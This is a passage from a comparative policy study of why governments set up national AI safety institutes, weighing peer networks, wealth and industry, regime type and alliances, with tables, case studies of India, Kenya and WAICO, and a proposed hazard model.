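The main objection to the peer-network explanation is that governments formed ties because they already wanted to test AI. These governments had good reason to seek each other out, and would have set up their safety bodies anyway. If so, the Network had little influence on their decisions to create them.

The dates of the founding members' decisions mostly support this objection. Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore and the EU all had a body before the launch in San Francisco, and Canada and South Korea had promised one months earlier. The Network could have affected when the Canadian and South Korean institutes opened, since both opened in the month of its first meeting, but it could not have caused the promises. It might have led only the other three founders to decide to create a body.

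CSIS took the inclusion of France, Kenya and Australia in the Network as a sign that more institutes were coming, and it was right about two of the three countries. France created INESIA two months after the Network's launch. But Inria and LNE, two of INESIA's main members, were already running a joint evaluation programme, and France was about to host a summit, so it is hard to give the Network much credit.

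Australia is a better case. It planned at Bletchley to invest in testing, agreed to all three documents at Seoul, and joined the Network, all without an institute. It announced one in November 2025, a year after joining. By then its officials had taken part in the language and agent tests, and may well have found that they needed a proper team. On the other hand, Australia had managed for a year without an institute and remained a member. Both readings fit the dates, and only Australian officials or their papers could show which is right.

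Kenya is the most revealing of the three because it had made the weakest commitment before it joined. It had signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the smaller group's statements. After two years of membership, it has not created an AI safety body, though its lack of money may be enough to explain that.

India and China set up bodies without being members of the Network, so membership was not necessary for creating one. The founders called themselves the "initial" members, but the list was the same in July 2026, twenty months later, so the prospect of joining has not attracted new members. If exclusion from the Network were a serious disadvantage, some government would probably have built an institute and asked to join by now.

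The comparison favours the summits. Nine of the eleven participants in the smaller session at Bletchley are now adopters, compared with two of the other eighteen signatories of the declaration. Excluding Britain and the United States, which announced their institutes that week, seven of the remaining nine participants are adopters. The governments in the smaller session also later met more often, so their higher rate of adoption is what one would expect if close contact mattered.

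But these governments were not a random selection. In their joint statement they spoke of working with governments that had "aligned interests and relevant capabilities", which describes most of those that attended. They were rich, friendly with the United States and mostly home to some AI research. Any of these traits could have led a government to create a safety body without the meetings, so a count of who attended is not enough to separate the effects of these traits from the effect of the meetings. The two exceptions, Germany and Italy, had the same contacts as the rest and still did not clearly create a national body. When Britain launched its institute, the German government said it was "interestedly taking notice".

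The peer-network explanation is convincing on when governments set up safety bodies and fairly convincing on what form those bodies took. Governments adopted them in clusters around meetings, and the governments that met most often built or named bodies that could work together. The explanation is much less convincing on why certain governments wanted a body at all. Its best case is Singapore or Australia, but neither case rules out that the government had already decided to set one up.

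### What one government can give another

Institutes can give each other some kinds of help with almost no effort. Adan and colleagues listed information that institutes could share at little risk, such as how a country set up its institute, which models it thinks need testing, the software it uses and what it counts as an AI incident. A new institute with this information could start work months earlier. It would also gain some legitimacy, because a finance minister who doubts the need for an AI testing team may be reassured to learn that several allies have one and want to work with her country's team.

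Other information is harder to share. An institute might hold back details of how a model is built, or techniques for drawing out its strongest abilities, in case a rival country or company used them to make better systems. Results about cyber-attacks or weapons can involve national security, and Adan and colleagues thought some of this work might be best left to governments that already share intelligence. Companies may also be less willing to let one institute test a model if they expect nine others to see the results. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) reviewed public information on 24 countries and found that joint exercises and the sharing of risk information across borders were still among the clearest gaps. Their method would miss anything governments share in confidence.

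One government cannot give another access to a company's models. The pilot test avoided this problem because Meta had published Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download. For an unreleased model, a foreign institute needs the developer's agreement and sometimes the US government's as well, as the British institute learned in 2026. Governments with access could share their findings instead, as they planned at Bletchley, though this would weaken the case for a testing body in every country. Adan and colleagues thought it might be wasteful for every country to create an institute just to join the Network, and mentioned regional bodies as an alternative. Germany and Italy already have something close to a regional body in the EU's AI Office.

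Peer governments also don't usually fund each other's safety bodies, so a government that wants its own engineers has to find the money for their salaries at home. At the Network's launch, governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated images, text and other synthetic content. South Korea and Australia committed their money to their own research programmes. Only the American government's share, $3.8 million, was expressly for work in poorer partner countries, and it was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025. Cooperation can also strain a small body, because, as CSIS pointed out, it takes staff time and possibly money.

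## The case for wealth and domestic AI industry

Governments may share methods and software, but each pays its own testers, so perhaps countries set up AI safety bodies when they can afford them and either have an AI industry to protect or hope to attract one. Eight of the ten national adopters are high-income countries. The other two, China and India, have much lower incomes per head, but they have huge economies, many engineers and their own AI companies.

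Explaining the spread of AI safety bodies by wealth and domestic AI industry requires few assumptions. Governments with similar means and industries might have reached similar decisions without any help from scientists, secretariats or summits. This explanation also fits the many countries that endorsed public testing at Bletchley or Seoul but then set up no body to do it, since employing a team of engineers costs much more than signing a declaration.

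### Capacity, stake and competition

Wealth and industry could work through three separate causes: state capacity, a stake in the AI business, and competition for investment and status.

State capacity means money, engineers and computing power. Money is probably the smallest obstacle, because the American and Canadian bodies have had budgets of about $10 million a year or less, which many middle-income governments could afford. Engineers are harder to get, since anyone able to test a frontier model could earn far more at a company that builds one. If capacity is decisive, rich countries should adopt first, and poorer governments that want a safety body should stall at the planning stage or pool their efforts. But capacity can't explain why a government wants a safety body.

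A government has a stake in AI safety if its own companies build or export AI. For example, a South Korean developer that sells a chatbot to foreign hospitals might win customers more easily if a state laboratory had tested the chatbot. If this stake is decisive, safety bodies should appear where the developers are, and the country with the largest developers should spend the most. Almost every country also uses foreign AI and could be harmed by it, but this shared risk can't explain why only some governments set up safety bodies.

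Competition matters if a government wants its country to look like a serious place to build AI, or wants a say in international talks. If so, new bodies would probably appear soon after those of rival countries, advertise themselves abroad and put few burdens on companies. Competition could also discourage a government from creating a body, since a minister might think that investors prefer a country without official testers.

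Of these causes, only competition is a form of policy diffusion, because capacity and stake would lead a government to act whatever others did.

### The assessment of 24 countries

The most recent evidence on income comes from *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, which the Beijing-based World Internet Conference published in November 2026. The study, led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, measures how ready 24 countries were to deal with the risks of frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August 2026.

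The researchers divided readiness into six dimensions and 22 indicators. Under these indicators, they checked each country for evidence of 130 specific facts, such as a law in force or a published test result, and recorded yes or no for each. The answers placed the country in one of five tiers on each indicator. The top two tiers meant that it had "relatively stable arrangements".

| Dimension | Indicators | Share of ratings in the top two tiers |
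|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 4 | 51% |
| Risk monitoring, early warning and response | 3 | 44% |
| Coordinated governance and capacity building | 4 | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 3 | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 4 | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 4 | 27% |

The sample contained 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income countries and three poorer ones: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. The high-income group scored highest on overall readiness, with stronger rules, safety research, evaluation and specialist bodies. The other two groups had similar, much lower scores. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's team concluded that income was associated with readiness but did not fully explain the differences between countries.

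Some of this evidence supports the capacity explanation. The three poorer countries were especially weak in technical safety and evaluation, the work that most needs engineers. Across the sample, 16 countries had stable arrangements for setting standards, but only 11 had them for safety research. The researchers say progress in research and adversarial testing was uneven because both depend on specialist teams, accumulated tools and steady investment.

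The similar scores of the two less wealthy groups are harder to interpret. If readiness rose steadily with income, the poorest group should have scored lowest. But it had only three members, including India, which has far more AI researchers than most countries at its income level. India alone might have raised the group's score. Others can check this because the researchers published each country's rating on each indicator, but they did not combine the ratings into overall country scores.

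There are other reasons to treat the assessment with caution. The researchers chose countries partly because enough public information was available on them, and warned against applying the results to others. They gave France, Germany and Italy credit for EU law, which raised the high-income group's score for a reason that has little to do with wealth. A "no" meant only that they had found no evidence. The writing group came entirely from Chinese institutions and the Conference itself, although one of the two leaders works at Cambridge and the contributors included foreign experts. The published criteria make crude bias unlikely, and readers can compare China's ratings with those of the United States on each indicator.

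The biggest problem with using readiness to explain adoption is that the two overlap. Two of the 130 facts are whether a country has a national AI safety institute and whether it belongs to a specialist safety mechanism such as the Network. A new institute that published a risk report could also raise its country's rating for safety research. Some of the rich countries' lead may therefore result from having set up these bodies.

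Counting the bodies themselves avoids this circularity. The table uses the World Bank's income groups to compare the national adopters in the Conference's sample with those among the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration.

| Group | High-income countries with a body | Other countries with a body |
|---|---|---|
| World Internet Conference sample | 8 of 13 | 2 of 11 |
| Bletchley signatories | 8 of 18 | 2 of 10 |

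The large gap in the first row is weak evidence, because that sample happens to include all ten national adopters and leaves out rich countries such as Switzerland and the Netherlands. The Bletchley list is a fairer sample, though Britain chose whom to invite. If income made no difference to adoption, a gap at least as large as the second row's, and in the same direction, would still arise by chance about one time in five. Income probably matters, but more than half of the rich signatories have no body of their own.

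### Rich countries without a body

Ten high-income signatories of the Bletchley Declaration have not clearly set up a national AI safety body. Five of them, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, belong to the EU and can leave the work to its AI Office. The other five are better counter-examples: Switzerland, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Chile, though Chile has a smaller economy.

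The Emirates are the hardest of these cases to explain. The country can pay for engineers and data centres, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi has built the Falcon family of language models, and the government wants the country to be a centre of AI. All three economic causes are present, so we would expect it to have a safety body. The lists of safety bodies may have missed a small Emirati unit, but if they haven't, wealth and industry together are not enough to produce one.

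A defender could reply that only frontier developers give a government a strong enough stake, and that the Emirates have none. This would remove the Emirates as a counter-example but add Australia and Singapore, which both adopted without a frontier developer. The Gulf states might also have judged that official testing would not attract investors, or might even worry them. That is plausible, but it shows how flexible the competition explanation is, because a wish to attract AI companies can account for both a body in Singapore and the lack of one in Abu Dhabi. To be useful, the explanation would have to predict which governments would expect a testing body to help.

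### Britain's spending without the largest developers

Britain has the largest budget of any adopter, but under the stake explanation the United States should, because the largest developers are there. Britain does have a domestic industry to protect, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. However, DeepMind's owner is American, and the British institute opened an office in San Francisco to be near the companies.

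Competition for status explains the British case better. In its 2024 comparison, *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*, OMFIF, a think tank that mostly studies central banks, judged that Britain was determined to become central to the global discussion of AI safety and had no immediate interest in imposing duties on companies. Sunak's ministers had already promised to make the country the home of AI safety.

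OMFIF saw a related motive in Canada, where the institute was part of a wider public investment in AI and was meant to strengthen the country's position as a possible leader in the field. The institute came under a strategy that covered commercialisation as well as research and standards. But governments justify almost any technology spending in terms of leadership, so these stated aims are weak evidence of whether either country would have set up an institute without them.

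A country that relies on foreign models may also need its testers more. A British minister who wants to know what an American model can do has fewer ways to find out than American officials, who can call on their own regulators, courts and security agencies. If so, having the largest developers at home could even make a government less willing to spend on a testing body.

### India's institute

India is the best evidence that a country with a low average income can still have the capacity and the stake. In March 2024 its government launched the IndiaAI Mission, a programme to build the country's AI industry, with a budget of 10,372 crore (103.72 billion) rupees, roughly £940 million at that year's exchange rate. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026) reports that 4,563 crore of this was for computing power and 1,971 crore for developing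 AI models. By June 2026 the Mission had secured more than 45,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and in November the government presented three Indian models. India still depends heavily on foreign chips, cloud services and advanced models.

Companies had a say in the institute's design. Hindustan Times' *Govt mulls setting up Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* described a meeting on 7 October 2024 at which officials consulted Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Indian industry groups, universities and campaigners. According to people who knew about the meeting, officials said the institute would help to set standards without regulating companies or stifling innovation. The ministry also asked how the institute could work with its foreign counterparts.

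Mohanty and Bharadwaj had expected companies to support an institute, but a Carnegie Endowment (2024) essay reported that many feared having one more office to deal with. Its author thought sceptics saw the foreign institutes as rule-making bodies, and asked why India needed to copy any of them. The companies' stake therefore seems to have influenced the institute's powers more than whether it would exist.

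The government chose a "hub and spoke" model when it announced the institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the Mission would incubate the institute, and universities and companies would join as partners and take on projects. This spares the government from competing with companies for a large permanent staff. In a later call for partners, IndiaAI tasked the institute with finding safety approaches relevant to the developing world.

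It is less clear whether the institute fully exists. The call for partners described it as established, and New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, wrote in March that it was working with universities, start-ups and ministries. But in October the Mission's chief operating officer, Sudeep Shrivastava, said that 13 safety projects were in place and that more would follow the institute's "formal constitution" (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). At the same event Mayank Vatsa, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology in Jodhpur, complained that India had not produced a single AI safety benchmark. If a country counts as an adopter only once its institute is formally constituted, India does not yet qualify, and China is the only adopter outside the high-income group.

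A shortage of money or administrative skill is unlikely to explain the delay. India's governance guidelines of November 2025 recommended the safety institute, a group to coordinate ministries and a committee of experts. Mint's *AI governance* (2026) reported that the ministry set up the group and the committee in April 2026. The Mission has also found billions of rupees for chips and models. India seems to have had the means for a full institute but to have cared more about building AI than testing it.

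### Kenya's seat without a body

Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, joined the Network as a founding member but has no AI safety body. The capacity explanation predicts this for a government that is interested but short of engineers and computing power. Kenya does seem interested. Its digital masterplan calls for assurance that AI systems are safe before they are widely used, and in September 2026 an official told a meeting in Nairobi that a national AI policy had reached the draft stage, according to The Standard's *Kenya moves towards AI policy*.

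The case also shows that a government can gain status from AI safety without paying for a laboratory. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reported in September 2026 that Kenya was working on a declaration about AI safety with Britain, Australia and other countries, as part of an effort to put itself at the centre of global discussions of AI. Kenya's special envoy on technology has led much of this work. If an envoy can win Kenya a place in these discussions, the country has little reason to hire testers for the sake of status.

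Later that month Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research. Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*, noted that the company had named Kenya in a threat report only days before. Anthropic had removed an account that one person was using to produce Kenyan political content on a large scale. Kenya holds a general election in 2027 and has good reason to want its own means of finding such misuse, but in this case the developer found it.

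Some African experts doubt that a body on the British model would deal with their countries' main problems. Liz Orembo, who sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, distinguishes between risks that come from what a model can do and risks that depend on where and how people use it. Her examples of the second kind, in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026), are a credit-scoring system that excludes informal workers and a medical translation tool that fails in a language nobody had tested. A model could pass every test for dangerous capabilities and still cause either harm. So Kenya might lack a safety body partly because its government doesn't want the sort that others have built. Either low income or low demand would keep Kenya off a list of adopters, so its absence is weaker evidence for the capacity explanation than it first appears.

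### The proposal for an African institute

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a single AI safety institute for Africa. The institute would test models developed on the continent, study regional risks, help governments respond and represent African priorities abroad. The paper also proposes tests in more than 25 African languages, an early-warning system for AI-generated disinformation, and a yearly forum on AI safety under the African Union.

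They acknowledged that no African country had a dedicated safety institute or office. Of 41 African countries in a global index of responsible AI, only 11 showed any activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, by government or anyone else. Only Kenya had evidence of government policy, government action and work outside government. The index used data from November 2021 to November 2023, when almost no country had an AI safety body, so it probably understates what African governments do now. Experts living abroad, academics and civil society did much of the existing research.

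The most obvious shortage is computing power. Segun and colleagues wrote that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and that this makes it hard for African groups to run complex automated tests on frontier models. They therefore wanted the new institute to secure access to advanced computing. Capital FM's *Africa is racing to write AI rules, but who are they for?* put Africa's share of the world's data-centre capacity at 0.6 per cent, compared with nearly 45 per cent for the United States.

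One shared institute would ease these shortages because dozens of governments could use the same engineers and computers. It could also build on what Africa already has, including data protection laws in 36 countries and teams that respond to computer security incidents. But governments would have to agree on who pays for the institute and where it is based, and it might make national bodies seem unnecessary, as the AI Office may have done in Europe.

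Foreign money has already helped fund AI safety research in Africa. In October 2025 the University of Cape Town opened a hub on AI safety, peace and security, one of 13 laboratories in a Canadian-backed development programme, according to iAfrica's *UCT Launches African Hub on AI Safety*. A British official spoke at the launch. The hub could train future testers, but it is a university project, and no African government has made it a national AI safety body.

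Eswatini, a small, lower-middle-income country, may provide a better test of the capacity explanation. On 27 October 2026 its standards authority, a state body, launched an AI safety and standards centre with AICE Africa, which supplies expertise in AI governance. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reported that the partners proposed a laboratory to assess AI systems against international standards and local conditions. The centre will begin with the authority's own operations, including an AI platform for its certification and inspection work, so it does not yet count as an adoption. If the laboratory opens and its staff test advanced models, Eswatini will have done something that several much richer countries have not.

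## The case for regime type and geopolitical alignment

Wealth and industry do not explain why Australia, which has no frontier developer, built an AI safety body while the United Arab Emirates did not, but politics might. Eight of the ten national adopters are democracies by most accounts, and seven are the United States and its military allies. The first fact supports the claim that democracies are more likely than autocracies to create an AI safety body. The second supports a separate claim, that governments copy their allies, whatever their own form of government.

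### Why democracies or allies might act first

The argument that democracies are more likely to set up AI safety bodies is mostly about blame. If an AI system helps somebody attack a hospital's computers, a minister who faces elections, a free press and a parliament will have to explain what she did to prevent it, and she can point to a testing body. Scientists in a democracy can also publish alarming results without permission, and state testers can criticise a national company without embarrassing a ruling party that has promoted it. An autocracy might test AI models just as thoroughly, but it would probably do so inside a ministry or security service and publish little. The weakness of this argument is that a minister could protect herself from blame equally well with a new law or regulator.

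The alliance claim is mostly about trust. Tests of whether an AI model can help with cyber-attacks or biological weapons produce results that a hostile state could use, so governments prefer to share them with countries they already trust with secrets. Four of the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) have an AI safety body; New Zealand does not. Allies also tend to use the same American models and cloud services, so a flaw that one of them finds probably matters to the rest. A government that wants to hear about such flaws has a reason to set up a body its allies' testers can work with. If this claim is right, allies should set up similar bodies early, while rivals stay out or build something different.

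### Counting democracies and allies

The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration allow a rough test of both claims. The table counts China, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates as autocracies. It counts countries as allies if the United States has committed to defend them through NATO or a Pacific treaty. As before, the strict count leaves out consortia and existing organisations that took on the role.

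| Bletchley signatories | With a body, broad count | With a body, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| Autocracies | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| All others | 8 of 22 | 6 of 22 |
| Allies of the United States | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Neither the United States nor its allies | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

On the broad count, autocracies adopted about as often as the other signatories. Some of the labels are debatable. V-Dem, an academic index of democracy, has rated India an electoral autocracy in recent years, meaning that its elections are not free enough to count as democratic. Counting India as an autocracy would put the autocracies slightly ahead. But Britain invited few autocracies to Bletchley, and most of those were rich or powerful. Among all the world's states, democracies would look more likely to adopt.

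The gap between allies and other countries is clearer. If alliance had no effect, a gap as large as the one in the strict count would arise by chance about one time in a hundred. Most of the allies are rich, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it. Among high-income signatories other than the United States, six of the ten allies have a body on the broad count, compared with one of the seven others. Allied governments also met each other more often to discuss AI, and these figures can't separate the effect of the alliance from the effect of those meetings.

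The strict count makes it hard to choose between the two claims, because all six countries on it are democracies and are either the United States or its allies. It leaves out Singapore, China and India, the adopters that could help separate the effect of regime type from that of alliance.

### Singapore, China and the non-aligned democracies

Singapore is the strongest counterexample to the claim that democracy favours adoption. The same party has governed since 1959, and V-Dem rates the country an electoral autocracy. Yet Singapore was among the first five adopters, and its institute became one of the Network's most active members. Its ministers had much less reason than British ministers to fear that voters would punish them over AI.

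The alliance claim fits Singapore better, but imperfectly. American warships and aircraft use Singapore's bases, and its first partner in AI testing was Britain. But it has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, and it has also worked with a government-backed laboratory in China. A small trading state may want testers whom both sides respect, more for commercial and diplomatic reasons than out of loyalty to an ally.

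China is difficult for both claims because it is an autocracy and a rival of the United States, yet its experts took the idea of a dedicated institute from Britain and America. A defender of the democracy claim can point out that the Chinese association has no testers of its own, which is roughly what one would expect from a ruling party that wants a voice abroad but no independent checks at home. A defender of the alliance claim could say that China created a counterpart so that its rivals could not speak for the whole field. This is plausible, but if both friendship and rivalry lead governments to create these bodies, the claim no longer predicts which governments will.

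If democracy were the main cause, democracies outside the American alliance system should have set up AI safety bodies fairly often. India did, but Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, which also attended the Bletchley summit, have not clearly done so. All three are poorer than most adopters, so the democracy explanation could still hold if a government also needs enough money to set up a body. India is harder to explain by alliance, because it has moved closer to the United States without becoming an ally, and it set up its body without joining the Network.

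### An index of fifteen international arrangements

Regime type might also affect adoption indirectly, through the international groups a country can join. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared fifteen international arrangements for governing AI, from treaties to summit declarations. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. They wanted to know whether the way a group chooses its members is related to its purpose.

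They recorded each arrangement's condition for entry, such as shared values, technical capability, location in a region, or simply being a state. They also rated the breadth of its membership from 0 to 1 and its emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries from 0 to 2. They scored its formal structure out of five, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

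To compare aims, the researchers read each founding text and gave 0, 0.5 or 1 to its emphasis on several families of principles. Five of these went into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The index can run from −2, for a text concerned only with rights and safety, to +3. The EU's AI Act scored −2.0, which is possible only with a score of 1 for both rights and safety and 0 for everything else: (0 + 0 + 0) − (1 + 1) = −2.

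| Rule for entry | Arrangements and their orientation scores |
|---|---|
| Shared values | Council of Europe treaty −1.5; G7 Hiroshima Process −1.5; Global Partnership on AI −1.0; the Network −1.0 |
| Technical capability | OECD principles −1.0 |
| Region | EU AI Act −2.0; guide by ASEAN, the South-East Asian bloc, 0.0; African Union strategy +1.5 |
| Club | Bletchley −1.0; Seoul −0.5; statement by the BRICS group of emerging economies +2.0 |
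| Open to every state | UN dialogue and scientific panel 0.0; UNESCO recommendation +1.0; China's 2023 initiative +1.5; World AI Cooperation Organization +2.0 |

Guey and colleagues concluded that the bodies that screen members by shared values are the same ones that lean towards rights and safety. All four values-gated arrangements have negative scores, but so do four others, including the AI Act, which has the lowest score of all. The AI Act could arguably go in the top row, because a country must be a democracy to join the EU. The Bletchley Declaration is a better exception, because it scored the same as the Network and China signed it. A group can therefore concentrate on safety without screening members by type of government.

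The researchers scored the Network as values-gated, which is questionable because it had no formal procedure for admitting members and Singapore was one of its founders. Its members were certainly friendly with the United States, but that is a different test from sharing democratic values. If the Network were counted as a club instead, the pattern would still hold, but the evidence would be very thin, with only three values-gated arrangements left, all with negative scores.

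The researchers also chose the fifteen cases from more than a hundred so that each of four political blocs would be represented. This makes opposing camps easier to see and may make the field look more divided than it is. They did not check whether a second person would assign the same scores, though they published their data so that others can.

Because the index subtracts some scores from others, it can also give different arrangements the same result. An arrangement that gave full weight to sovereignty, development, openness and safety, but none to rights, would score 3 − 1 = +2. One that gave full weight only to sovereignty and development would score 2 − 0 = +2. The +2.0 for China's proposed organisation therefore does not show whether that organisation would neglect safety.

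### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and it was still a proposal when Guey and colleagues published their draft in June 2026. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai. Ten were African and twelve Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The full list, in РИА Новости's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026), includes Russia, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela, but also Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Senegal and South Africa. Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Georgia, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Singapore and India were in neither group.

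The law professor Magliveras (2026) reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. Its stated purposes are to make AI available to everyone, expand cooperation on fair terms, close the gap in access, and deal with AI's risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". WAICO covers only civilian uses. Its functions include matching members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, building skills, aligning national strategies and technical standards, and encouraging open-source development.

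None of these purposes or functions involves members creating national AI safety bodies. The closest provisions, on skills and shared good practice, could cover help with setting up a testing laboratory if members wanted it. WAICO's council can also create subsidiary bodies, which could include a shared laboratory. But when China ratified the agreement in November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and building capacity in the global South, as 曹 and 孙 (2026) reported in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He put the number of founding members at 38.

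At least one member's reasons for joining had little to do with testing either. Kazakhstan hoped to help shape AI standards, attract investment and become a regional centre for AI, according to The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). It has an AI law, a presidential council on AI and a large supercomputer, and it offered to host WAICO's first meeting and a regional office. Kazakhstan joined WAICO for the kinds of economic reasons that led some other governments to set up safety bodies.

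The signatures allow an early check of three predictions that Guey and colleagues made in June. They expected WAICO to attract mainly developing countries outside the Western-led bodies, and it did. They expected no political test for members, and the agreement is open to all states, although the council has to approve applications. They also expected little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI. Of the 37 countries that had signed by the end of July, only Brazil, Senegal and Serbia were members of the Partnership at the end of 2022, and none was a founding member. On paper, WAICO now has much of the formal structure that it lacked when the researchers gave it one point out of five, including a secretariat and voting rules.

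Most governments have therefore sorted themselves into different groups, but Kenya is a founding member of both WAICO and the Network. Belonging to both makes sense for a government that wants British testing methods and Chinese technology, and so far neither side seems to have made Kenya choose.

China is the only adopter among those 37 signatories. If governments copy their partners, some of the others might now set up associations like China's. That would be strong evidence for the alliance claim, especially if it followed talks in WAICO and the countries had little contact with the Network. It is too early to expect this. China became the first country to ratify the agreement only in November, and Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gave 26 November 2026 as the date it enters into force.

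### Whether "safety" names the same task

Counting adopters in different political systems makes sense only if their bodies do roughly the same job. Guo and Zhang (2026) argued in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that official texts from the EU, the United States and China use "safety" to mean different things. They measured which words tended to appear near "safety", or near *anquan*, the Chinese word for both safety and security, in laws, executive orders and strategies from 2023 to 2025.

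Their computer program moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which words fell inside it together. For any two words *x* and *y*, they calculated a standard measure called normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) × *p*(*y*))] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows that contain the word *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share that contain both words. The result is 1 if the words only appear together and 0 if they appear together as often as they would by chance.

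| Texts | Words closest to "safety" | Windows containing the closest word |
|---|---|---|
| EU | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) | 975 |
| United States | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225) | 15 |
| China | stability (0.242), testing (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) | 135 |

Guo and Zhang concluded that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They thought this made coordination between the three extremely difficult, because officials would be governing different things even if they agreed on the same term.

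The evidence is strong for the European result but weak for the American one. Since the window moves one word at a time, a single use of a word normally falls into 15 windows. "Robustness" and "reliability" therefore seem to have occurred only once each in the American texts, while "health" must have appeared at least 65 times in the European ones. The Chinese result lies in between, with "stability" used at least nine times.

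Even if all three results held, they would not fit a division between democracies and autocracies, because the EU and the United States differ from each other as well as from China. The second-closest word in the Chinese texts is also "testing", which is nearer to the British institute's work than anything at the top of the other two lists. Chinese and British testers may well look for different things. A Chinese official might want to know whether a chatbot would spread rumours that cause unrest, and a British one whether it would help somebody write malicious software. Both would need engineers who can attack a model and measure how it responds.

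Researchers from different political systems have agreed on some of this work. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who led their assessment from Beijing and Cambridge, recommended testing for dangerous capabilities before release whenever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. They also wanted countries to coordinate evaluations so that results would be comparable. Their immediate concerns were crime, false information and failures of critical systems, and they thought catastrophic risks were less well understood. These concerns are compatible with much of the British institute's work. Guo and Zhang studied policy texts and acknowledged that practice might differ from them, so countries may differ less in how they test than in their laws.

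### When the government changes and the regime does not

The American texts in the study include Executive Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. A change of government can alter a country's approach to AI safety faster than its political system changes.

Under Biden, the United States proposed the Network and was its first chair, but under Trump it did not take part in the 2025 language and agent tests. It remained a democracy with the same constitution throughout, so regime type cannot explain the change. The party in power better predicted how the American government would use its safety body.

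The objection is weaker at explaining which countries set up a body. The American and British institutes both survived a change of government, and none of the eleven adopters has abolished its body. Regime type could still affect whether a country creates one, even if later governments disagree about its purpose. It might also affect how steady the policy is. China's leadership moved from an initiative in 2023 to a proposed organisation in 2025 and a signed agreement in 2026, with no rival party to reverse it. But this is only one comparison between two unusual countries.

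The American change of course is harder to reconcile with the alliance claim. If governments copied Washington, interest in new safety bodies should have faded among its allies after Trump took office in January 2025. But Australia announced its institute that November and kept the word "safety" in the name. It may have been following Britain or Japan, or carrying out a plan made while Biden was president. A defender of the alliance claim therefore has to explain which ally a government will copy when its allies disagree.

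## Whether the rival causes can be told apart

Australia's reasons remain unclear, and similar doubts remain about most other adopters. With enough countries, a researcher could reduce these doubts by estimating statistically how much each cause raised the chance of adoption among otherwise similar governments. Nobody seems to have published such a study of AI safety bodies, though a recent working paper would be easy to miss. Surveys such as the one by Araujo and colleagues describe the bodies but do not estimate what led governments to create them. The closest statistical work deals with regulatory agencies, and a growing literature compares national AI strategies.

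### A model of the yearly chance of adoption

A discrete-time hazard model suits the problem well. The hazard is the probability that a country without an AI safety body sets one up in a given year. Each country counts once a year until it adopts, and then leaves the data because it can no longer adopt for the first time. The model is:

logit *h*(*i*, *t*) = *a*(*t*) + *b* · *x*(*i*, *t*) + *r* · *s*(*i*, *t* − 1)

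- *h*(*i*, *t*) is the hazard for country *i* in year *t*.
- logit *h* is the natural logarithm of the odds, *h* / (1 − *h*). Working with odds keeps the hazard between 0 and 1 whatever the other numbers are.
- *a*(*t*) is the baseline for year *t*, which is the same for every country. It would be high in a year when some event alarmed all governments equally.
- *x*(*i*, *t*) is a trait of the country itself, such as its income, its regime type, its membership of the OECD, or whether worried scientists have access to its ministers. The number *b* measures how strongly the trait affects adoption. A model with several traits has a separate *b* for each.
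- *s*(*i*, *t* − 1) is the share of the country's peers that had adopted by the end of the previous year, and *r* measures their influence. If *r* is positive, peers' bodies encourage adoption, and if it is negative, they discourage it.

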